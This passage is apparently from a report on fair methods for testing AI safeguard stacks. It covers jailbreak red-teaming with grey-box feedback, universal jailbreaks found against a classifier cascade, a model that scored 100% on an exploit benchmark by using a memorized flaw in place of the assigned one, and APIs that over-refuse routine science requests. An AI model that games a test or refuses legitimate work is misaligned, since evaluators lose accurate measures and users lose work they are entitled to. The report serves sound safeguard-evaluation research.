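Access matters as much as time. The four outside firms that tested Astra had grey-box access, meaning they could see part of what happened inside the system. They knew which stage had blocked each attempt, so they could work on one layer at a time. They also knew OpenAI's policies from earlier launches, and they submitted their successful attacks so that staff could reproduce them and fix the weaknesses.

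The fairest comparison would run two rounds of tests. In the first, the open stack would face the same testers as the commercial one, with the same feedback and enough time for them to learn how it works. In the second, testers would have the access that real attackers have, because equal access hides the advantage attackers get from practicing on a downloaded guard.

Testers should also check whether a successful attack produces a useful answer. Some jailbreaks garble the request so much that the model gets worse at the task. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The Anthropic team therefore counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many of the graders' criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

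### What zero failures shows

Companies often report that testers found no failures. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar attempts. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure.

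Even that holds only for attempts like those in the test. Three hundred rewordings of one jailbreak reveal very little about a different jailbreak. In 569,000 queries, paid attackers found no jailbreak that made Anthropic's two-stage cascade answer all the target questions in full detail. The formula would put the failure rate below one in 190,000. But experts outside the bounty program, using automated tools and much effort, found universal jailbreaks for that system.

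OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's system card a few days after launch, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A test that finds no failures is still useful, as long as the report states how many attempts were made and who made them.

### Delay, cost and versions

A guard that catches slightly more may not be worth having if it doubles the wait. Testers should measure the time until the first word appears and until the answer is complete, and report the slowest 1% of cases as well as the typical one. They should state the hardware used and include network time for both systems.

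The most useful cost figures let other operators work out their own costs. The first stage of Anthropic's cascade costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The average cost is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second stage on all traffic, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. An operator whose users ask far more borderline questions could use 30% instead of 10% and get 0.63.

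A fair comparison needs dates because commercial products change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says that ChatGPT got new versions of GPT-5.6 that month, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. A report that only names "GPT-5.6 Sol" could be referring to either version.

Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four closed models in July 2026, only weeks after the first run, to measure how much this matters. The table shows the share of high-risk requests each model refused.

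| Model | First run | July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini went from last place to second. An open stack that refused 60% would have beaten Gemini in the first run and lost to it in July without changing. Testers should therefore run both systems over the same few days, with the prompts in mixed order, and repeat the test later.

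Michaelov and colleagues recommend that providers let users choose an exact version and keep old versions available for a reasonable time. They know of no company that firmly commits to doing this. Even with an open stack, testers should record what software and hardware they used and whether they compressed the weights to save memory, because these can also change a model's behavior.

### Hidden layers and leaked tests

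Testers usually can't tell from a refusal which layer caused it. Some APIs return a code when a filter has blocked a request, and Marshall and colleagues recorded these codes. They found that the API's filter had gone from causing none of Gemini's refusals to causing almost all of them. Without the codes, a tester might have assumed that Google had retrained the model.

Filters can also hide the model's own behavior. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested AI agents on biology tasks. An API filter blocked 40% of all tasks before the model could respond, and the model refused another 20%. The filtering left only a small sample for judging the models.

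Even a known filter may contain several parts. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* notes that the team couldn't separate the closed providers' classifiers from their other safeguards, such as probes. The team had also found that the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific requests more often than those that concealed a danger, but outsiders can't tell which component needs fixing.

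Public tests have a different weakness, because their questions and answers end up in training data. OpenAI found a clear case of this in ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100%. Given one known browser flaw, Astra failed to exploit it, then used a different flaw it had memorized. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. A guard model can likewise score well on a public moderation set if its developers trained it on that set.

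Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder for developers to train on them. MLCommons' *Technical Users* explains that the official AILuminate test uses a hidden set of prompts and a private grader. SecureBio shares BioTIER only with AI developers and verified researchers. But sending secret prompts to a hosted chatbot also gives them to the company that runs it, which could add them to its training data. AILuminate's online practice test may also weaken secrecy, because it uses about half of the full set and a developer could record the prompts as they arrive. Testers should write some new prompts for each round.

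### Permission to test

Testing safeguards often means trying to break them, and the terms of use may forbid that. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included getting around guardrails. The wording was frequently vague, so researchers had to guess whether their work was allowed. A researcher who guesses wrong could lose their account mid-study.

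Providers can also keep their results out of a comparison. AILuminate lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that met its requirements but were left out because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for their results to be withheld. If providers with weak results are more likely to opt out, the published grades will make the field look safer than it is.

One remedy, proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is a safe harbor that would protect researchers who test in good faith from both lawsuits and account suspensions. The protection would apply only to researchers who followed published rules, and someone could check afterward whether they had. The proposal is modeled on computer security, where many companies already invite outsiders to report flaws under set conditions.

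These were still proposals in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that, before any legislation, companies publish explicit permission to test, set up channels for reporting problems, and promise not to retaliate. It is unclear how many have since made all three commitments. OpenAI's arrangement with its four testers gives similar protection in practice, but only to firms that OpenAI chose.

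### What companies would need to disclose

Companies could make fair comparisons possible without publishing their classifiers. The table lists what outsiders would need most.

| Disclosure | What it would allow | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| A version number and change log for the safeguards as well as the model | Testing the same system twice | Everyone |
| The detailed policy, or many examples on both sides of each boundary | Separating classifier mistakes from different rules | Everyone, except for dangerous details |
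| The false positive rate on real traffic, with the matching recall on a named test | Setting an open stack to the same operating point | Everyone |
| Scores for the bare model, for the model with classifiers, and for the full chatbot | Measuring what each layer adds | Everyone |
| The number of attacks, the hours spent, and the attackers' skill and access | Judging what a clean result means | Everyone |
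| The layer that blocked each request | Finding the cause of a refusal | Vetted testers |
| Direct access to the classifiers | Comparing them with open guards on the same conversations | Vetted testers |

The last two rows carry the most risk, because feedback on each layer also helps attackers. OpenAI already gives some of this feedback to its outside testers, so it could extend the arrangement to researchers who compare products. The aggregate figures are much safer to publish, because knowing that a filter wrongly stops one harmless conversation in 2,000 is very useful to an operator choosing between two stacks but of little use to an attacker.

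Developers of open guards, whose weights are already public, should also list the datasets they trained on. Testers need that list to know which public tests are still fair to use.
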